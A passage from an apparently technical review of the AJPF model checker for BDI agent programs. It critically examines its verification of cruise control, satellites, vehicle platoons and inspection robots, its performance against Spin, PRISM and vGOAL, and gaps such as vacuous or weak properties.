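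The bottom plan is also questionable. The program treats a failure as repairable when the thruster is on its first fuel line, so this plan makes the agent abort while it still believes a second line is available. That may be sensible caution about an unreliable thruster, or it may waste a good fuel line. The theorem with four assumptions doesn't settle which, because it excludes runs in which a break leads to an abort.

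### A safe distance between two cars

Adaptive cruise control drives a car at a chosen speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had already done the physical analysis in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), which proved that cars never collide if they start a safe distance apart and their controllers follow certain rules. They proved this for two cars in KeYmaera, then extended the result to any number of cars and lanes.

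The central rule tells the following car when it may accelerate. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration d stops after a distance of v²/2d. Let the follower have position x_f and speed v_f, and the leader x_l and v_l. Every car can brake with a deceleration of at least b, and none can exceed B. In the worst case the leader brakes at B and the follower manages only b. The follower still stops behind the leader if

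x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B

This condition assumes that both cars brake at the same moment. In practice, the follower may take up to ε seconds to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at its maximum rate, A, for all of that time. It then travels εv_f + Aε²/2 before braking and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. Its braking distance from that speed is

(v_f + Aε)²/2b = v_f²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

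Adding the distance travelled before braking gives the full rule:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Dennis and colleagues omit the term εv_f when they reproduce this rule in both the preprint and the published paper. The term is the distance the follower covers during the reaction time at its original speed, which matters a lot at motorway speeds. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, and ε = 0.5 seconds. The full rule requires a gap of about 55 metres, while the version without the term requires about 34. With a gap of 40 metres, the shorter rule would allow the follower to accelerate. If the leader then braked as hard as possible, it would stop after 56 metres, but the follower would need 111 metres and would hit it.

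### What AJPF proved about the car

The cruise-control agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes that the distance is safe and that the driver is pressing neither pedal. When the distance stops being safe, a plan tells it to brake. Dennis and colleagues found four inputs in its abstraction engine: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. AJPF then proved

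□(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The check took 6 minutes 57 seconds and covered 7,127 states.

The proof would succeed with either version of the distance rule, because model checking doesn't calculate the rule and `safe` appears and disappears at random. In tests, the environment applies the rule and sends the abstraction engine only the result, so the agent never receives the distance. Dennis and colleagues say they assume that `safe` is calculated correctly. The missing term shows how an error in the rule could make `safe` wrong without affecting the proof, although we can't tell from the printed formula whether their test program had the same error.

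This property is also weaker than what the collision proof requires. When the distance is unsafe, Loos and colleagues require the follower to brake with a deceleration of at least b, unless it has already stopped. The property checked with AJPF restricts only acceleration, so a car that drove at a steady speed into a stationary queue would satisfy it. The agent's program includes a plan for braking, but the published results include no proof that the agent always brakes when it should. Dennis and colleagues say their check shows that the agent obeys the constraints in the collision proof, but it establishes only the one on acceleration. To use the collision proof in full, an engineer would also have to show that the car brakes within ε seconds, which requires a timing analysis.

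The check still serves its stated purpose of showing that adding goals and road rules does not interfere with a safety constraint. This matters more in the version with several lanes, where the agent follows the UK Highway Code by keeping left and overtaking on the right. The agent has seven inputs, including whether there is a slower car ahead and whether each neighbouring lane is safe. AJPF proved that the car moves right only if it believes that doing so is safe, and likewise for moving left. The proof took 23 minutes 19 seconds and explored 8,366 states.

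### Impossible inputs and missing ones

The cruise-control check includes cases in which the driver is reported to be braking and accelerating at the same time. A driver would rarely do both, but Dennis and colleagues question whether the combination is impossible, since a faulty sensor could report it. This is a convincing reason to include these cases, because the agent has to do something if it receives both reports. Its plans give priority to the brake.

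Extra inputs also can't make a false safety property pass, because they only add runs on which it could fail. Their cost is a longer check and possibly a false alarm. Missing inputs are more dangerous, because AJPF can then report success without having explored something that really happens. The satellite checks restrict their inputs heavily, so they are no longer over-approximations of everything a satellite may encounter. A successful check can mislead in several ways, and an engineer can look for each of them:

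- Someone overlooks an input. Dennis and colleagues selected the inputs by hand and hoped to automate the work for this reason. An engineer can search the abstraction engine's code again after every change, and can compare the list with a log of the beliefs that arrive when the real system runs.
- The check restricts an input's values, as when only the x thruster can fail. The published tables list the values supplied, so a reader should compare them with everything the hardware can report.
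- Inputs change only when the agent acts. A thruster can really fail while the agent is still choosing a plan, but the satellite checks never supply that news until the next action. The engineer can repeat a small check with new inputs each time the interpreter requests percepts, as in the search robot's check.
- The check leaves out corrupted or hostile messages. The leader's list contains only messages that the satellites' own programs can send, and Dennis and colleagues explicitly exclude unknown and malicious agents. If outsiders can reach the radio link, the engineer needs to add false and conflicting messages to the random inputs.
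- An assumption never holds. A theorem of the form "if planning succeeds, the satellite reaches its position" is automatically true if planning never succeeds in the check. The engineer can ask AJPF to prove that the assumptions fail on every run. If it finds a counterexample, that run satisfies the assumptions and the theorem has some content.
- The formula is weaker than its description. One property of the leader is supposed to mean that it never believes it has given a satellite two positions at once. The printed formula only rules out a satellite at the left having both the middle and the right positions as well, so a satellite with the left and middle positions would pass. Replacing an "and" with an "or" would fix this. Trying the formula on a deliberately faulty program can expose such a mistake.

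Some false assumptions become visible only when the system is running. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) addresses this problem with three kinds of checks. AJPF checks the rover's agent, and Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, checks the interface through which the agent receives information. Runtime monitors check whether the designers' assumptions about the environment hold during operation. A monitor can detect a failed assumption, but the designers still have to decide what the rover should do next.

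## Speed, rival tools and later use

AJPF is slow, as its developers admit. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher, Webster and colleagues compared it with two earlier checks of a scenario in which one robot finds rubbish on a five-by-five grid and carries it to a second robot, which burns it. For the earlier checks, members of the group had written the robots in AgentSpeak and used Java PathFinder and Spin, a widely used model checker. For AJPF, they rewrote the robots in Gwendolen. All three checks tested the same property, about what the first robot eventually intends and believes during its search.

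| Checker | States | Time | Average time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 s | 0.0002 s |
| Java PathFinder, earlier version | 236,946 | 18 h | 0.27 s |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 h | 1.4 s |

AJPF explored a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long. Spin turns a model into a C program, which compiles to fast machine code, and each step in the model is a small operation. A step in AJPF is usually a whole reasoning cycle, made up of many Java instructions. Java PathFinder's virtual machine, itself a Java program running on an ordinary Java virtual machine, carries out each instruction. Treating a whole cycle as one step reduces the number of states but makes each one take longer to reach.

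The fall from 18 hours to 9 is weak evidence about AJPF's design, because Java PathFinder had become much faster in the meantime. The developers concluded only that a framework for many languages was unlikely to be slower than their earlier single-language tool.

The number of states also grows exponentially as agents are added. The developers saw this in simulated auctions and in a scenario where a manager offers tasks to other agents in turn, with at most six agents competing for the work. Such growth is normal in model checking, but this checker spends so long on each state that it reaches its practical limit early.

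### A platoon without a plan for delays

Work on vehicle platoons took AJPF past that limit. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about five metres apart. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked the Gwendolen agent that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. They used AJPF to prove, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes the leader has agreed to let it join. Checking this agent took around 12 hours.

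Kamali and colleagues also wanted two procedures for communication delays, one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay and one to dissolve the platoon if the delay could not be fixed. AJPF failed to verify any property when these procedures were included, so they left both out of the checked program. This omission is a more serious limitation than slow verification, because a real platoon needs some response to late messages.

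Kamali and colleagues checked the platoon as a whole with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. They built a model of a leader and three vehicles by hand, and Uppaal checked its properties in under three seconds. AJPF checks each agent with messages that may arrive at any time, while Uppaal checks the timing with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. Kamali and colleagues prove that the two results can be combined if the agents' reasoning takes no time and no property mixes belief with timing, as "believes within five seconds" would.

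The hand-built model then has to match the program and the vehicles. To test the match with the program, the authors wrote temporal properties of the model and checked that the agent's code satisfied them too. Uppaal confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, but the paper's durations for the separate steps add up to between 30 and 70. The confirmed range would fit if adjusting a gap took 15 to 25 seconds instead of the stated 5 to 15.

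Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, kept this division of work and added reasoning about the road space each vehicle needs. They still described AJPF as resource-heavy and unable to check timed behaviour.

### Building the model once

Engineers tend to check a program against several small properties, and AJPF runs the whole program again for each one. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018), in *Two-stage agent program verification*, avoid this by using AJPF to build a model that a faster checker can reuse. They took the idea from Hunter and colleagues, who had done something similar for the agent language Brahms. With Spin as the second checker, the procedure is as follows:

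1. The engineer lists the beliefs, goals and actions that the properties mention.
2. AJPF explores every run of the program without testing a property. It numbers each state and records which items on the list are true there and which states can follow.
3. AJPF writes this graph in Spin's input language. Each state becomes a labelled block of true and false values, with jumps to its successors.
4. Spin checks each property against the graph.

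Dennis, Fisher and Webster tried this on the leader of a group of four satellites. The basic property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. They then lengthened the property by adding premises. One was that whenever the leader has told a satellite its position, the leader eventually believes that the satellite is holding that position.

| Premises | AJPF alone | AJPF building the model | Spin checking it |
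|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| four | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| five | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting the model to Spin saves almost no time for a single property, because building the model takes nearly all the time. It saves time when one model is reused for several properties. AJPF alone took 80 minutes in total for the five properties it could handle. The model built for the longest property records everything the others mention, so on these figures an engineer could build it once and check all six in about 23 minutes. Spin also handled the longest property, whereas AJPF ran out of memory for nested calls while building the automaton.

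The export also has drawbacks. When AJPF is used alone, it can abandon a branch once nothing on it could violate the property, whereas a model meant for reuse has to include every branch. A certification body would also have to accept two tools instead of one. On the other hand, Spin has had decades of development, and Dennis, Fisher and Webster admit that they have much less assurance that AJPF's own temporal-logic code is correct.

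Exporting to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, makes it possible to ask questions that AJPF cannot answer. The programmer attaches probabilities to the environment's random choices, and AJPF copies them onto the branches of the model. In one example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects a possible collision 90% of the time. PRISM calculated

P=? □(P(collision) → ◊A(ua, evade))

In this formula, "P=?" stands for the probability to be computed, and P(collision) means that a collision threat is present in the environment, whether or not the aircraft has detected it. The probability that the aircraft always responds to a threat by eventually taking evasive action was 0.9.

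The proof in AJPF alone shows that the aircraft evades if it believes there will be a collision. PRISM's result starts from the actual threat, so it takes the sensor's reliability into account. In this example, PRISM only returns the 90% that the programmer entered, so the result tests the export more than it shows anything new. The models were also small. The largest aircraft model had 408 states; AJPF built it in 19 seconds and PRISM checked it in 1.3 seconds.

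### Trusting the interpreter

AJPF checks a program as a particular interpreter runs it. This causes little difficulty for Gwendolen, because the same interpreter can run the agent in the finished robot. Other languages already have interpreters of their own. Dennis, Fisher, Webster and colleagues built an AIL interpreter for GOAL, but it implements a variant of GOAL's published mathematical definition. For instance, it represents GOAL's "capabilities", which update an agent's beliefs, as plans for goals. They did not prove that the variant behaves identically to the published definition, although they thought such a proof was feasible. Proving the Java code correct would have been a further, larger task.

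AJPF checks a GOAL program running on the AIL version of the interpreter, so an engineer who then runs the program on GOAL's standard interpreter can't be sure that the result still holds. Dennis, Fisher and Webster compare the choice of interpreter to the choice between C compilers, and suggest using the AIL version where certification matters. However, the standard interpreters are often faster, easier to use and more up to date.

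Even with the same interpreter throughout, AJPF could miss some faults because it shares the code that evaluates beliefs with the program. If a fault in that code made the cruise-control agent appear to believe `safe` when the belief was absent, the car would accelerate and AJPF would report that the agent believed the distance was safe. An independent test of the interpreter's belief code could reveal the fault.

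### Two rival checkers

*Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2010) describes a checker built directly on an interpreter for a subset of GOAL. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024), this checker was faster than both AJPF and a Maude-based checker on a problem in which a single agent stacks blocks. However, it has been tried only on single agents, and it cannot reduce the number of states.

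Yang and Holvoet, of KU Leuven in Belgium, criticise AJPF for being slow and for the doubt about its interpreters. Their alternative, vGOAL, is a language based on GOAL for specifying an agent's decisions. A translator computes every state a specification can reach and passes the resulting model to NuSMV or Storm, two established model checkers. Yang and Holvoet tested vGOAL on three mobile robots that carry parts around a warehouse and compete for space.

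Their results show the same bottleneck as AJPF. For the largest case, with 45,743 states, the translator took almost seven hours to build the model, and NuSMV took 24 minutes to check it. A case with 16,139 states took 57 minutes in total, compared with 79 minutes for the satellite check with 16,609 states. The computers, programs and contents of a state all differ, so these figures aren't enough to tell which tool is faster, but the difference doesn't appear dramatic. Yang and Holvoet leave a direct comparison with Gwendolen and AJPF to future work.

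A shortcut is to check each robot alone and then every combination in which each robot has a single goal. This reduced the checking time for the largest case to 25 minutes. If the shortcut finds an error, the specification is faulty, but the theorem supporting the shortcut does not establish that a specification is sound when no errors are found.

vGOAL has a clearer advantage in faithfulness. Yang and Holvoet prove on paper that their algorithm produces a model equivalent to the specification, whereas the AIL's developers gave no such proof for GOAL. The proof covers the algorithm but not the translator's code. The algorithm as printed also has a slip, since it looks for finished states in a set it has just emptied.

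| Checker | What it covers | A reported result | What an engineer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | Gwendolen, GOAL, SAAPL and others, including groups that mix languages | 23,655 states in 9 h | Java PathFinder, the AIL interpreter and AJPF's temporal-logic code |
| AJPF with Spin or PRISM | the same languages | 408 states in about 20 s, with PRISM | Java PathFinder, the AIL interpreter, the export and the second checker |
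| Jongmans and colleagues | single agents in a subset of GOAL | faster than AJPF at stacking blocks | the GOAL interpreter and a purpose-built checker |
| vGOAL | vGOAL specifications with one or more agents | 45,743 states in 7 h 21 min | the vGOAL interpreter, the translator, and NuSMV or Storm |

### Robots near holes and nuclear waste

In 2018, Dennis published the MCAPL framework in the *Journal of Open Source Software*, which reviews software as well as papers. She and Fisher published a book, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, in 2023, and her manual covers the 2024 release. Outsiders can therefore use the tools, but the two outside teams above built their own checkers. Dennis, Fisher or their former Liverpool colleagues took part in all the robot studies below, so those studies are better evidence of what the method's developers can do with it than of how easily others could adopt it.

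*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), funded by the Verifiable Autonomy project, studies a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. The robot's "consequence engine" simulates each possible action and keeps those with the least bad outcome for people, then for the robot. AJPF explored every combination of four outcomes for each of four possible actions. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to leave a person in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

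For the whole robot on a small grid with two people, AJPF could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach. PRISM calculated that one person never falls and the other falls with a probability of about 0.72. Dennis and colleagues attribute the second person's falls to the robot moving first to a far corner. They also had to rewrite the engine for the AIL, since Winfield's physical robots ran a Python program. The proof therefore applies to the rewritten engine, not to the code that controlled those robots.

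*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes work that began in 2018, when all six authors were at Liverpool, and first appeared in 2022. They simulated a rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store, wrote a contract for each part of its software, and used AJPF to check the agent's contract. One property required the rover to inspect each point after reaching it, but the `inspect` action doesn't specify which point. A rover that skipped point 4 could therefore satisfy the property by inspecting point 5. They noticed this and added a version based on the agent's beliefs, although the printed formula also omits the point's number.

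The researchers tested navigation in 47 simulated runs. The rover stopped 21 centimetres from its target on average. They concluded that it met its contract, which allowed a tolerance of 25 centimetres, although the worst run ended 43 centimetres away.

In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis at the University of Manchester used a much smaller agent as a safety device for an inspection robot. Its only plan is to stop the robot when a laser sensor detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The proved property uses "eventually" because AJPF can't express the "immediately" in the requirement. They also used Dafny to prove that a stop request overrides the robot's other movement commands. In their laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time.

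The AJPF result may be vacuous. The published excerpt from the test environment randomly supplies the belief `stopped` but never `too_close`. If the full environment does the same, AJPF never checked the case the property covers, and even an agent with no plans would pass.

### Where learned components fit

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, dated 2022 but posted in June 2026, gives a clear rule for combining machine learning with BDI agents. The agent makes the main decisions, such as where a rover goes next, and machine learning handles only narrower functions, such as classifying images. Its authors, two of whom had worked at Liverpool, had not built or checked the design. The paper cites principles, written by team members with staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, that call for autonomous components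 to be as transparent and verifiable as possible. The principles show a regulator's interest in this general aim but don't endorse AJPF.

Luckcuck and colleagues, including Fisher, also expect engineers to test learned components and reserve formal proof for parts such as planners. In the satellite's design, a learned classifier would sit below the agent and help supply its beliefs, so a misclassified image would give the agent a false belief, just as a stuck pressure sensor would.

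Safe-ROS gives learned components more freedom by letting neural networks control the robot's routine movements while the agent only watches for danger and intervenes. Model checking is also faster, because an agent with one plan has few runs to check. However, the agent protects only against dangers that its rules cover and its sensors can detect. It also needs a safe response, and Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop beside a hazard.
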